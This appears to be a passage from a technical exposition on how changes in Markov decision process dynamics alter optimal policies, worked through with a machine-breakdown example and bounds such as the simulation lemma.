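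- A working machine is now worth only 0.8 more than a broken one, because the optimal values are 8 and 7.2. Breakdowns therefore cost less than the old values imply, which contributes −0.042.

The total is 0.088 in favor of "gentle".

The third term depends on V*′, which one would need to solve the new problem to find. A bound on it gives a sufficient condition instead. Let κ be the total variation distance between P′_a and P′_b, and let R be the range of V*′ − V*, meaning its largest entry minus its smallest. The third term is at most γκR in size, so the new Q* is certain to rank b above a if

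γ(ΔP_b − ΔP_a)V* > g + γκR

How useful this condition is depends on what one knows about R. The general perturbation bound gives R ≤ 18D at γ = 0.9, and with that bound the condition never holds, however often the machine breaks.

But the owner also knows that a broken machine is worth 0.9 times as much as a working one under any policy, and that V*′(Working) must lie between 8, which gentle running guarantees, and the old 9.174. R is therefore at most 0.1 × 1.174 = 0.117. At p = 0.4, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.160, below the 0.248 on the left, so "gentle" must be better. With this value of R, the condition holds for every breakdown rate above 0.278, which is the true threshold.

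### From a wrong choice to lost reward

A preference of 0.088 means that the owner loses 0.088 by running the machine hard once and acting optimally afterwards. An owner who keeps the old policy loses that amount again at every hard run.

To add up these losses, follow the old policy through the new environment from a starting state s₀. At each step, compare the optimal value of the current state with the reward received plus the discounted optimal value of the next state. The average shortfall in state s is V*′(s) − Q*′(s,π(s)), the gap that the old policy forgoes there. Now multiply the shortfall at step t by γ^t and add up all the steps. The optimal value of every state after s₀ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. What remains is the optimal value of s₀ minus the expected discounted reward under the old policy, which is the loss:

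V*′(s₀) − V′^π(s₀) = Σ N(s) · [V*′(s) − Q*′(s,π(s))]

Here N(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s under the old policy and the new dynamics.

This identity is a form of the performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). The cancellation works for any function in place of V*′, as the proof in *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) shows.

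For the machine at p = 0.4, the old policy earns exactly 1 on each visit to Working, so the discounted number of visits equals the policy's value, 7.353. The policy gives up 0.088 on each of these visits. It gives up nothing in Broken, where there is only one action. The loss is therefore 7.353 × 0.088 = 0.647, which matches the direct comparison.

We can also compute the loss by replacing V*′ with V′^π and following the new optimal policy instead of the old one. Gentle running spends all 10 discounted steps in Working and at each step gains the 0.065 found by the exact test, which again gives 0.647. Because total discounted visits always add up to 1/(1−γ), the loss is at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest improvement that the exact test finds. Computing this bound only requires evaluating the old policy, and for the machine the bound equals the loss.

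### States that the policy never reaches

In states that the old policy never reaches, N(s) is zero, so a wrong choice there adds nothing to the loss. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, played with exceptional skill even though it may have chosen badly in many positions that never came up against expert opponents. But N(s) counts visits in the new environment, and a change in dynamics can bring the old policy to states it never reached before, where its choices did not previously matter.

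An agent can also lose reward because of what lies in a state it never visits. Suppose an agent can open one of two doors. The first leads to a prize worth 2, and the second leads to a room with two levers. The left lever gives a prize worth 1 and the right one gives nothing, so under the old policy the agent opens the first door and would pull the left lever if it were ever in the room. After the change, the right lever gives a prize worth 5.

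The exact test finds no improvement at the doors, because opening the second door and then following the old policy leads to the left lever, which is worth only 0.9 after discounting. It finds an improvement only in the room, which the agent never enters. The agent still loses 2.5, because opening the second door and then pulling the right lever is worth 4.5. The loss identity places this loss at the doors, since the wrong door has a gap of 2.5 and one visit, while the wrong lever has a gap of 4 but no visits. It can do this because it uses Q*′, which assumes optimal choices after the first one.

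Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a similar sum, over episodes of fixed length, to measure how rationally a trained agent acts in a changed environment. The sum is over the states that the agent visits and uses the optimal Q-function there. By the finite-horizon version of the identity, it equals the agent's whole shortfall in expected reward when the optimal policy is among the candidates. This holds even though the paper describes its perspective as local, since it judges each action by itself.

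They also give an upper bound on how much of the difference between training and deployment comes from the change of environment. When the dynamics change, this bound grows with the square of the episode length. They predict from their theory that such changes make agents less rational, and their experiments support this. But an upper bound alone doesn't show that a change does harm. Raising the machine's breakdown rate from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the dynamics, but the loss stays at zero.

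### Bounding the loss in advance

Sometimes one needs a guarantee before solving the new problem or evaluating the old policy in it. The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) derive the standard bounds for a policy computed from an inaccurate model. Here, the inaccurate model is the old environment and the true system is the new one.

One of these bounds adds two mismatches and multiplies the sum by 1/(1−γ). Each mismatch is the largest difference between the results of applying a Bellman operator to the old optimal values under the old and new dynamics. For the machine at p = 0.4, the mismatch is 0.248 for the operator that follows the old policy and 0.117 for the operator that takes the best action. The second is smaller because switching to "gentle" limits the damage. The bound is therefore 10 × 0.365 = 3.65. A simpler bound, 2/(1−γ) times the largest mismatch for any action, is 4.95.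 The true loss is 0.647.

The table compares the sharper bound with the true loss for several breakdown rates.

| New p | Discounted hard runs | Gap forgone per run | Loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.475 | 0 | 0 | 1.651 |
| 0.3 | 7.874 | 0.016 | 0.126 | 2.826 |
| 0.4 | 7.353 | 0.088 | 0.647 | 3.651 |
| 0.6 | 6.494 | 0.232 | 1.506 | 5.303 |
| 1 | 5.263 | 0.520 | 2.737 | 8.606 |

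The best policy switches abruptly at p = 0.278, but the loss from keeping the old one starts at zero and grows gradually, so an owner who keeps it slightly past the threshold loses little. The bound grows as soon as p exceeds 0.1, so it can never show that the loss is zero. Showing that requires the exact test or the half-gap guarantee.

A decomposition in *Approximate Planning* helps to explain why the bound is so loose. Applied to the machine, it splits the loss into three parts:

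loss = rise in the value of "always gentle" + fall in the value of "always hard" − old lead of "always hard"

At p = 0.4, this is 0 + 1.821 − 1.174 = 0.647. The old policy's value fell by 1.821, but it started 1.174 above the new optimal value. The bound of 3.65 is the sum of 2.477, the most the old policy's value could fall under the bound's assumptions, and 1.174, the change in the optimal value. The 2.477 is too high because it assumes 10 discounted hard runs instead of 7.353. The 1.174 is exact, but here it reduces the loss because the optimal value fell. The bound has to add it because the optimal value might rise in another problem.

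*Approximate Planning* derives its own bound by dropping the old lead and replacing each of the other two parts with the largest change in any policy's value. This gives 2 × 1.821 = 3.64, almost the same figure.

If we know only the total variation distance and that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound becomes 2γδ/(1−γ)². With δ = 0.3, the bound is 54, although no policy could lose more than 10.

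According to Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, Fox did perhaps the earliest work on this question, approximating MDPs by ones with finitely many states. Whitt and Müller later generalized the results. Bozkurt and colleagues extend the bounds to problems where costs have no upper limit, such as steering a system whose cost grows with the square of its distance from a target. In such problems, the largest loss over all states can be infinite, so they divide the loss in each state by a weight that can grow with the state.

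### Losses that the agent can and cannot notice

The three-part split shows that a policy can fall behind because its own value drops or because another policy's value rises, and the two cases look very different to the agent.

In the example so far, the change affects only the results of the action the agent takes. Before the change, each hard run was worth 9.174. Under the new dynamics, the reward plus the discounted old value of the next state averages 8.927, or 0.248 less. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Policy-Transition Optimization for Fast Policy Transfer*, use the fact that such prediction errors, discounted and summed along the agent's path, equal the change in its policy's value. Here the loss is 7.353 × 0.248 = 1.821. The agent can therefore estimate its loss from its own experience and its old value function, without first working out the new dynamics.

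The agent can't tell from this whether to change its policy. At p = 0.2 the policy's value also falls, by 0.700, but no other policy would do better. To know that "gentle" is the better choice at p = 0.4, the agent must also know that the results of gentle running have stayed the same.

The new bearings cut overdrive's breakdown rate from 50% to 10%, which is still the rate for hard running. Overdrive pays 1.05 per run, so the owner now gives up 0.050 on each hard run. Under the old policy the owner makes 9.174 discounted hard runs, so keeping that policy loses 0.459.

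If an owner always runs the machine hard, no statistical test on their data could detect the improvement in overdrive, however much data they collect. The probability of any sequence of states and rewards under the old policy depends only on the results of the actions it takes, and none of those have changed.

The owner may be earning more than before. If the new bearings cut the breakdown rate to 5% for both settings, the value of always running the machine hard rises from 9.174 to 9.569. But the best policy, always using overdrive, is worth 10.048, so the owner still loses 0.478 by not switching.

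Two well-known maze experiments with Dyna-Q, an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, show the same difference. In one, a barrier closed the agent's short route to the goal after 1,000 steps, and a longer route opened elsewhere. The agent wandered behind the barrier for a while without reward, then found the new route. In the other, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps while the agent's usual route stayed open, and Dyna-Q never switched to it. Its model contained no shortcut, so further planning made the agent less likely to look for one.

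A variant called Dyna-Q+ did find the shortcut. When planning, it adds a bonus to each action's predicted reward, and the bonus grows with the square root of the time since the agent last tried that action. The agent therefore keeps retrying actions it had rejected. When nothing has changed, these checks lower the policy's value. For example, if overdrive still breaks the machine half the time, using it in 1% of runs lowers the value by about 0.026.

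## Slower repairs and random restarts: changes that act indirectly

Suppose the breakdown rate stays at 0.1 but spare parts become scarce, so each repair attempt takes one step and succeeds only with probability q. Running the machine hard or gently still leads to the same next states with the same probabilities as before, but if q is low enough, the owner should switch to running it gently.

A hard run earns an extra 0.2 now and adds a 10% chance that the machine is broken at the next step. "Hard" is therefore the better action as long as 0.9 × 0.1 × [V*(Working) − V*(Broken)] is below 0.2, or in other words as long as a working machine is worth less than 2.222 more than a broken one. When repairs always succeed, the difference is 0.917. With slower repairs,

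V(Broken) = 0.9 × [q · V(Working) + (1−q) · V(Broken)]

so a broken machine is worth 0.9q/(0.1 + 0.9q) times as much as a working one. At q = 0.2 this is 64%, down from 90%.

The discounted length of a repair is 1/(1−γ+γq), which is 3.57 steps at q = 0.2. Always running the machine hard is worth 1/(1 + γp/(1−γ+γq)) per step, compared with 0.8 for always running it gently. The two are equal at q = 0.289. At q = 0.2, starting from Working, running hard is worth 7.57 in total and running gently is worth 8, so keeping the old policy of running hard loses 0.43.

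In the earlier decomposition of the preference for "gentle", the old preference contributes −0.117, and the direct effect is zero because neither action's transition probabilities have changed. The correction for changed values contributes 0.175, which leaves 0.057 in favor of "gentle". This correction accounts for the whole reversal, whereas it was slightly negative when the breakdown rate rose to 0.4. Rechecking only the transitions out of Working, the one state where the owner has a choice, would therefore miss the problem.

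### Changes that combine and changes that cancel

If p and q can both vary, "always hard" is optimal exactly when

p ≤ 0.028 + 0.25q

Testing one parameter at a time can therefore be misleading. Doubling the breakdown rate to 0.2 or halving the success rate of repairs to 0.5 leaves "always hard" optimal, but if both happen, it is worth 7.53 and "always gentle" is worth 8. *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry* (Chan and Maaz, 2024) cites a review of cost-effectiveness studies in health care, in which 86% varied one parameter at a time and only 45% varied several together.

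Two changes can also cancel each other out. Suppose the machine breaks half as often, with p = 0.05, but q falls to 0.444, which doubles the discounted length of a repair. V*(Working) is still 9.174 and the action gap is still 0.117. Only the value of a broken machine changes, from 8.257 to 7.339. Whatever the rewards for hard running, gentle running and repair, these two changes together would not alter the owner's choice.

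Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, describes all changes of this kind. Two sets of dynamics give the same optimal actions for every reward function r(s,a) exactly when some invertible matrix L, with rows that sum to 1, satisfies

P′(·|s,a) = [P(·|s,a) + (1/γ) · e(L − I)] L⁻¹

for every state and action. Here e is the row vector with a 1 in the position of state s and zeros elsewhere. The same matrix converts the old values of any policy into the new ones, V′ = LV. For the machine, L has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 2), so the value of Working stays the same and Broken falls twice as far below it. Differences in value between two actions in the same state do not change at all.

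This property is much stronger than that of a change orthogonal to V*, which leaves Q* unchanged for one reward function. Batra shows that if every state has m actions and all transition probabilities are positive, changes with the stronger property occupy 1/m of the available dimensions, so they become rarer as the number of actions grows. If rewards may also depend on the next state and the agent has a choice in at least one state, almost every change in the dynamics alters the best action for some reward function.

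### Random restarts

Suppose that with probability λ at each step, the environment ignores the agent's state and action and draws the next state from a fixed distribution ν:

P′(s′|s,a) = (1−λ) P(s′|s,a) + λν(s′)

This applies equally to every action, but it may still change which action is best, because the optimal policies are now those of the old dynamics with discount factor γ(1−λ).

To prove this, write out the new Bellman equation:

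Q*′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ(1−λ) Σ P(s′|s,a) · max Q*′(s′,a′) + c

where c = γλ Σ ν(s′) · max Q*′(s′,a′). The number c is the same for every state and action, because the restart ignores both. Now subtract k = c/(1 − γ(1−λ)) from every entry of Q*′ and call the result U. Replacing Q*′ by U + k leaves the constants c + γ(1−λ)k − k on the right-hand side, and these add up to zero. So

U(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ(1−λ) Σ P(s′|s,a) · max U(s′,a′)

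This is the Bellman equation for the old dynamics with discount factor γ(1−λ). It has only one solution, so U is the optimal Q-function of that problem. Q*′ differs from U by a constant, so the two rank the actions identically and have the same action gaps.

Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove the result for restarts that are equally likely to lead to any state. Their proof also works for any other fixed distribution over restart states.

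If repairs always succeed, "hard" is best when γp is at most 0.25. At p = 0.3, γp is 0.27, so "gentle" is best. A 10% chance of a restart lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81, so its product with p falls to 0.243 and "hard" becomes best. The table gives the values from Working for restarts that leave the machine working and for restarts that leave it broken.

| Restarts at p = 0.3 | Always hard | Always gentle | Best policy |
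|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.874 | 8.000 | Gentle |
| 10%, into Working | 8.045 | 8.000 | Hard |
| 10%, into Broken | 7.321 | 7.280 | Hard |

By running the machine gently, the owner gives up 0.2 now for a better chance of having a working machine at the next step. Without restarts, that better chance is worth 0.216. With restarts, the next state doesn't depend on how the owner ran the machine one time in ten, so the benefit falls to 0.195, less than the 0.2 given up. Whether a restart helps or hurts the owner doesn't affect this comparison, because the owner can't influence it.

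The optimal value does depend on whether the change is favorable. In *How does the value function of a Markov decision depend on the transition probabilities?* (1997), Müller shows that the optimal value is monotone in the dynamics, given a suitable ordering of transition probabilities from worse to better. In the table, the optimal value rises from 8 to 8.045 with one kind of restart and falls to 7.321 with the other, but the best action changes in the same way in both cases.

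The switch happens at a restart probability of 7.4%, where the reduced discount factor is 0.833. Smallwood (1966), in *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting*, developed a procedure for finding the discount factors at which two policies are equally good and for mapping the best policy over a range of discount factors. He intended it for decision makers who do not know their discount factor exactly, but the same map shows which restart probabilities would change the best policy.

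A chance λ of ending the process with no further reward has the same effect on the ranking, since it also multiplies the value of the future by 1−λ. Rathnam and colleagues use both equivalences to compare ways of planning with a model estimated from little data. Two such precautions, lowering the discount factor and blending the model with uniform transitions, produce the same policy for the same λ.

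The proof requires λ and ν to be the same for all states and actions. Other disturbances that seem to treat all actions alike can have different effects. For example, Rathnam and colleagues also planned as if a random action sometimes replaced the chosen one. They expected this to make an agent more cautious near a cliff, where a slip brings a large penalty, and the method did do better there when the data came from random actions. Across their experiments, more accurate transition probabilities did not consistently lead to a policy with a smaller loss.

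### The least change that makes a policy optimal

One can also work backwards from a policy to the smallest change in the dynamics that would make it optimal. For the machine with p = 0.1, where repair is certain (q = 1), the only policy besides the optimal one is "always gentle", and the smallest change depends on how one measures size. If size is the sum of the total variation distances over all state-action pairs, the smallest change raises p by 0.178 and leaves repairs alone. If size is the largest distance for any pair, the smallest change raises p by 0.142 and lowers q by the same amount.

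Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) study this problem in general in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*. They are motivated by security, because someone might tamper with a training environment to make an agent learn a particular policy. They require the target policy's long-run average reward per step to exceed that of every other policy by at least ε. An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), also covers discounted rewards and simultaneous changes to rewards and dynamics.

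Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough to compare the target with its neighbors, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. With 100 states and two actions in each, there are only 100 neighbors.

The exact test already implies this when the margin is zero. For a positive margin, suppose the target beats all its neighbors by at least ε, and let σ be a policy that differs from it in several states. The target's advantage over σ is a weighted sum of the gains from switching σ to the target's action in one state at a time. This advantage is positive, so at least one of those switches improves σ. Repeating such switches until only one difference remains gives a neighbor of the target that is better than σ. The target beats this neighbor by at least ε, so it beats σ by more than ε. The argument relies on their assumption that every policy keeps visiting every state.

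The problem is much easier if only the rewards can change. Each policy then spends a fixed fraction of time in each state, so its average reward is linear in the rewards. Every comparison with a neighboring policy becomes a linear constraint, and finding the smallest change is a convex problem that standard methods solve efficiently. A solution always exists, because one can lower the rewards of the other actions as far as necessary.

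Changing the dynamics also changes the time spent in each state, so the constraints contain products of unknown transition probabilities and unknown visit frequencies, and the problem is in general no longer convex. It may also have no solution. If every action in every state gives the same reward, all policies have the same return under any dynamics, and none can be better than the others by a positive margin. Similarly, for the machine, no dynamics would make gentle running best if the discount factor is below 0.2, because even losing all future reward would reduce the return by less than the 0.2 that a hard run gains now.

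When a solution exists, Rakhsha and colleagues give lower and upper bounds on its cost. The lower bound is proportional to the target policy's initial disadvantage against its neighbors, adjusted for how often each neighbor visits the state where it differs from the target. The bound is smaller when states have large values under the target policy, because moving a given amount of probability then has more effect. The bound is also proportional to the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs. In a large maze, distant positions have no next state in common, so this overlap is zero and the lower bound gives no information.

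The upper bound comes from an explicit construction that leaves the target policy's own transitions unchanged and redirects the rival actions toward the state with the lowest value under the target policy. In the discounted machine problem, this state is Broken. If the owner otherwise runs the machine gently, a single hard run at p = 0.1 gains 0.128. Redirecting to Broken every hard run that leaves the machine working would reduce the value of a hard run by 0.648, so redirecting 19.8% of them cancels the gain. This raises p from 0.1 to 0.278, the threshold found earlier.

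The upper bound likewise divides the disadvantage to be overcome by the largest disadvantage that redirection could create. The numerator also includes an allowance for the margin, and this allowance grows with the longest expected time the target policy takes to get from one state to another. The denominator shrinks if the change has to preserve a larger share of each original transition probability. If redirection cannot create enough disadvantage, the construction fails, although some other change may still work.

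Because the construction does not change the target's own transitions, the target's values stay fixed, and the problem splits into a small convex problem for each rival action in each state. But this restriction can require larger changes. For the machine, the largest change in any pair is 0.178 with the restriction and 0.142 without it. In simulations with a chain of four states, Rakhsha and colleagues also found that unrestricted changes could be much smaller. Changing the rewards worked for every margin they tried, up to 1, but changing the dynamics became infeasible for margins above 0.85.

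*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (2024) infers transition probabilities that are consistent with an expert's actions, assuming that the reward function is known and the actions are all close to optimal. For example, if an owner with γ = 0.9 is known to choose optimally and always runs the machine hard, then p can't exceed 0.028 + 0.25q, even if nobody has recorded any breakdowns.

### How far the probabilities can vary

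The old policy can tolerate errors in the dynamics up to the size of the smallest change that makes some other policy equally good. For the machine, "always hard" stays optimal as long as no state-action pair's next-state distribution moves by more than 0.142 in total variation. The half-gap guarantee covers changes only up to 0.0071, a twentieth of this.

Lou, Hou and Lou (2020), in *Robust analysis of discounted Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities*, set out to find the range of transition probabilities over which a given policy remains optimal, noting that optimal policies may be quite sensitive to these probabilities. Tan and Hartman (2011) had treated the easier case of uncertain rewards in *Sensitivity analysis in Markov decision processes with uncertain reward parameters*. For a fixed policy and fixed dynamics, value is linear in the rewards, so the rewards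 for which the policy is optimal form a region with flat sides.

When transition probabilities are uncertain, the region can have curved sides and need not be convex. Chan and Maaz compute such regions exactly for the models that health economists use to compare treatments, in which patients move between health states and the alternatives are fixed in advance. The total reward in these models is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, and the denominator is always positive. Multiplying by the denominator turns a question such as whether a new treatment is better into a polynomial inequality, which their algorithm solves for all parameters at once.

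In one example, patients are healthy, sick or dead, and the probabilities of staying healthy and staying sick vary. The region where the total reward reaches a given target is not convex, so an analyst who tests points on a grid can be wrong to assume that every point between two successful ones also succeeds.

Chan and Maaz also reanalyzed a plan to deliver defibrillators by drone to people in cardiac arrest in Ontario. With p_u the probability that someone uses the delivered defibrillator and p_0 the first-year mortality of survivors discharged in the best neurological condition, a network of 20 drones is cost-effective if its cost is at most

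154.46 p_u − 132.46 p_0 p_u

times the original estimate. At the original study's default values, p_u = 0.457 and p_0 = 0.013, this is about 70 times. Even if bystanders used only 5% of the delivered defibrillators, it would be 7.6 times. The conclusion in favor of drones is therefore very robust to these three parameters, which the original study had varied only one at a time.

Exact regions are harder to obtain when a model has many successive decisions. In *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis in Sequential Decision Models*, Chen, Ayer and Chhatwal (2015) studied when to switch between three HIV drugs over ten decision points, a problem with 206 trillion possible treatment sequences. They drew each uncertain parameter at random from a plausible distribution, solved the MDP again, and repeated this 10,000 times. The share of runs that gave exactly the original policy showed which parameters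 the policy was most sensitive to.

They then varied all the parameters together and measured how much worse the original policy was than the new optimum. If decision makers would accept a result up to 20% below the optimum, the original policy was acceptable with 85% confidence. This second measure is more useful for deciding whether to keep a policy. At p = 0.3, the first measure would count the machine's optimal policy as changed, but keeping the old policy loses only 1.6% of the optimal value. According to *Sensitivity Analysis in Sequential Decision Models* (2016), the journal version of this work, most medical studies based on MDPs do not examine confidence in the policy they recommend.

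*MDPbiome*, a method for choosing interventions that move a microbial community toward a healthier state, uses a similar check. It estimates transition probabilities by counting observed transitions, then samples 1,000 alternative tables and finds the best policy for each. The samples vary most where the data contain few transitions, so the check tests the least certain parts of the model most severely.

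A designer may care less about whether a policy is still the best than whether it is still good enough. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, set a minimum acceptable value and find how far an agent's sensors can deviate from their assumed accuracy before the policy might fall below it. The worst-case value never rises as the allowed deviation grows, so they can find the limit by repeatedly narrowing an interval. In the machine example, an owner who needs a value of at least 8.5 can tolerate a breakdown rate of up to 0.196 under "always hard". Between 0.196 and 0.278, that policy is no longer good enough, but it is still better than "always gentle".

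## A rare irreversible failure over a long horizon

When repairs always succeed, running the machine hard is best whenever γp is at most 0.25. At p = 0.1 this holds for every discount factor γ, but if a failure is permanent, the best choice depends on γ.

Suppose an agent commits at the start to one of two posts. The well-paid post earns 1 per step and the safe post earns 0.5. In training neither post ever fails, so the well-paid post is worth 1/(1−γ), twice as much as the safe one. After the change, the well-paid post fails with probability ε at the end of each step, and from then on the agent earns nothing. Its value W now satisfies W = 1 + γ(1−ε)W, which gives

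W = 1/(1−γ(1−ε))

The safe post is still worth 0.5/(1−γ), so the well-paid post remains best as long as

ε ≤ (1−γ)/γ

This threshold is 0.111 at γ = 0.9, 0.0101 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0010 at γ = 0.999. Equivalently, for any fixed ε > 0, the safe post becomes better once the effective horizon exceeds 1/ε + 1 steps. The table shows this for ε = 0.01.

| γ | Effective horizon | Well-paid post | Safe post | Loss from keeping the old policy |
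|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.17 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.25 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 90.99 | 500 | 409.01 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99.02 | 5,000 | 4,900.98 |

The well-paid post lasts 1/ε = 100 steps on average, so it can never be worth more than 100, while the value of the safe post keeps growing with the horizon. Even if the safe post paid only 0.01 per step, the threshold would be 99 times higher but would still go to zero as the horizon grew.

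In the previous section, a constant chance that the process would end at each step acted like a lower discount factor for all actions. Here the chance of failure lowers the discount factor for only one post, from γ to γ(1−ε).

The threshold would be the same if the agent could move to the safe post at any time before a failure, rather than committing at the start, because it would face the same choice at every step in the well-paid post. The threshold does depend on the failure being permanent. If a failed post recovered with probability q per step, the threshold would be (1−γ)/γ + q. With q = 0.01, the well-paid post would be best at any failure rate up to 0.01, however long the horizon.

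### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma limits how much the value of a fixed policy π can differ between two sets of dynamics. Let P^π and P′^π be the matrices of probabilities of moving from one state to another under π, before and after the change. The Bellman equations for the policy are V^π = r + γP^πV^π and V′^π = r + γP′^πV′^π. Subtracting them, then adding and subtracting γP′^πV^π, gives

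V^π − V′^π = γ(P^π − P′^π)V^π + γP′^π(V^π − V′^π)

and therefore

V^π − V′^π = γ(I − γP′^π)⁻¹(P^π − P′^π)V^π

Jamieson states this identity for Q-functions. It is exact, and the usual lemma follows by bounding its two factors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so moving a probability of δ changes the expected value of the next state by at most δ/(1−γ). The inverse matrix adds up such errors over all future steps, whose discounted number is 1/(1−γ). Hence, for every state s,

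|V^π(s) − V′^π(s)| ≤ γδ/(1−γ)²

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) puts the factor of one half in the bound instead of in δ.

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original lemma, which looks rather different, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They wanted to know how much experience an agent needs before it can rely on a model estimated from that experience. Their lemma concerns the return over T steps and requires every transition probability to be accurate to within α.

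The proof treats paths through rare transitions separately. If a rare transition is one with probability at most β, and there are N states, the chance of taking one within T steps is at most βNT. These paths therefore contribute little to the expected return, even if the model is very inaccurate on them. On all other paths, an absolute error of α in a probability is a relative error of at most α/β, which compounds over T steps to a factor of at most (1+α/β)^T. Choosing β = √α makes both sources of error small when α is small enough.

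For a post with two states (working and failed), 100 steps and a tolerated error of 0.1 in the average reward, the constants in the proof require probabilities accurate to about two parts in a billion. Yet the well-paid post loses an average of 0.1 per step over those 100 steps only when ε reaches about 0.002. This gap didn't matter for Kearns and Singh's purpose, which was to show that the necessary experience grows only polynomially with N and T.

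### The tight form

At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the usual bound is 990, although no value exceeds 100. The earlier bound through V* also gives 990 for the well-paid post, because a failure moves the agent from the most valuable state to the least valuable one. Lobel and Parr (2024) found in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the excess comes from how the usual proof adds up errors over time.

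We can compare two runs of the same policy from the same state, one under the old dynamics and one under the new. While both runs are in the same state, their next-state distributions share at least 1−δ of their probability. We can therefore sample the two next states jointly, preserving each run's distribution, so that they match with probability at least 1−δ. The probability that the runs are identical through step t is then at least (1−δ)^t.

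Until they part, the runs earn the same rewards. After that, their rewards differ by at most 1 per step. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most 1 − (1−δ)^t. Discounting and adding up gives

|V^π(s) − V′^π(s)| ≤ Σ γ^t [1 − (1−δ)^t] = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)) = γδ/((1−γ)(1−γ(1−δ)))

Lobel and Parr reach the same result by tracking how much the two state distributions overlap at each step.

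The usual bound replaces 1 − (1−δ)^t in this sum with tδ. At δ = 0.1, tδ reaches 1 after 10 steps and 10 after 100 steps, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Capping tδ at 1 would lower the usual bound to 94.7, compared with 90.8 for the tight bound. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses such a cap for simulations with a fixed number of steps.

The failing post's value falls from 1/(1−γ) to 1/(1−γ(1−ε)), a loss exactly equal to the tight bound with δ = ε. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the value falls from 100 to 9.2. Lobel and Parr use the same example to prove that no smaller bound holds for all problems. It is the worst case because once the two runs differ, one goes straight to the worst state and stays there. In the machine example, runs that differ can reach the same state again after a repair. When the machine's breakdown rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2 at γ = 0.9, its value falls by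 only 0.700, while the tight bound is 4.74.

The usual bound exceeds the tight one by a factor of 1 + γδ/(1−γ). The two are nearly equal when δ is much smaller than 1−γ, and Lobel and Parr show that the usual bound is the best possible one that is linear in δ. At the well-paid post's threshold, γε = 1−γ, the factor is 2. The post has then lost half its value, while the usual bound allows a loss of its entire value.

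A better proof cannot remove the dependence on the horizon. A policy can lose up to a fraction γδ/(1−γ+γδ) of the maximum value, and for any δ above zero, this fraction approaches 1 as γ approaches 1. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from training models with a different objective.

### From the change in value to the choice of post

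Before the change, the action gap between the posts is 0.5/(1−γ). With the usual bound, the half-gap guarantee shows that the well-paid post stays optimal up to a quarter of its true threshold, whatever the discount factor. With the tight bound, this rises to a third. If the agent also knows that nothing has changed for the safe post, the value of the well-paid post can fall by the whole gap, rather than half of it, before the ranking changes. The tight bound then gives the exact threshold. The guarantee fell short by a factor of 25 for the machine. It comes much closer here, mainly because an agent in the safe post avoids the failures.

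Bounds on the loss are much larger than the loss itself here. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the well-paid post is worth 90.8 less than before. It used to be worth 50 more than the alternative, so an agent that still chooses it loses 40.8. Lobel and Parr bound the loss by twice the error in value, which is 181.7 in this case.

*Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) gives a bound that grows with the cube of the effective horizon and comes to about 392,000. Csáji and Monostori wanted to show that a policy computed from a slightly wrong model cannot be arbitrarily bad, and for a fixed discount factor any finite constant is enough for that. An earlier bound on the change in the optimal value grew with the number of states, and they improved that bound too.

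### Average reward

For a system meant to run indefinitely, one may prefer to maximize the long-run average reward per step, without discounting. Csáji and Monostori point out that their bounds do not cover this case. With γ = 1, the Bellman operator is no longer guaranteed to bring two functions closer together, and the bounds would require dividing by 1−γ, which is zero.

The well-paid post has an average reward of 1 if it never fails. If the failure probability ε is above zero, the post eventually fails and its long-run average is 0. The best achievable average drops from 1 to 0.5 as soon as ε is positive. An agent that keeps the old policy then averages 0.5 less per step than the best policy, whether ε is one in ten or one in a billion.

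The discounted value, multiplied by 1−γ to put it on the same scale, is

(1−γ)W = 1/(1 + γε/(1−γ))

This approaches 1 as ε goes to zero with γ fixed, but it approaches 0 as γ goes to 1 with ε fixed above zero. So whether a tiny failure rate is negligible depends on how it compares with 1−γ.

Csáji and Monostori suggest that discounting can still approximate the average-reward problem. Every finite MDP has a discount factor above which the optimal policies for the discounted problem also maximize the average reward. A policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1 is called Blackwell optimal. For any ε above zero, choosing the safe post is Blackwell optimal, but it is optimal only when the discount factor exceeds 1/(1+ε). This threshold approaches 1 as ε shrinks, so no single discount factor is high enough for every small failure rate. At ε = 0, any discount factor gives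 the right answer. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, note that the required discount factor is a discontinuous function of the MDP.

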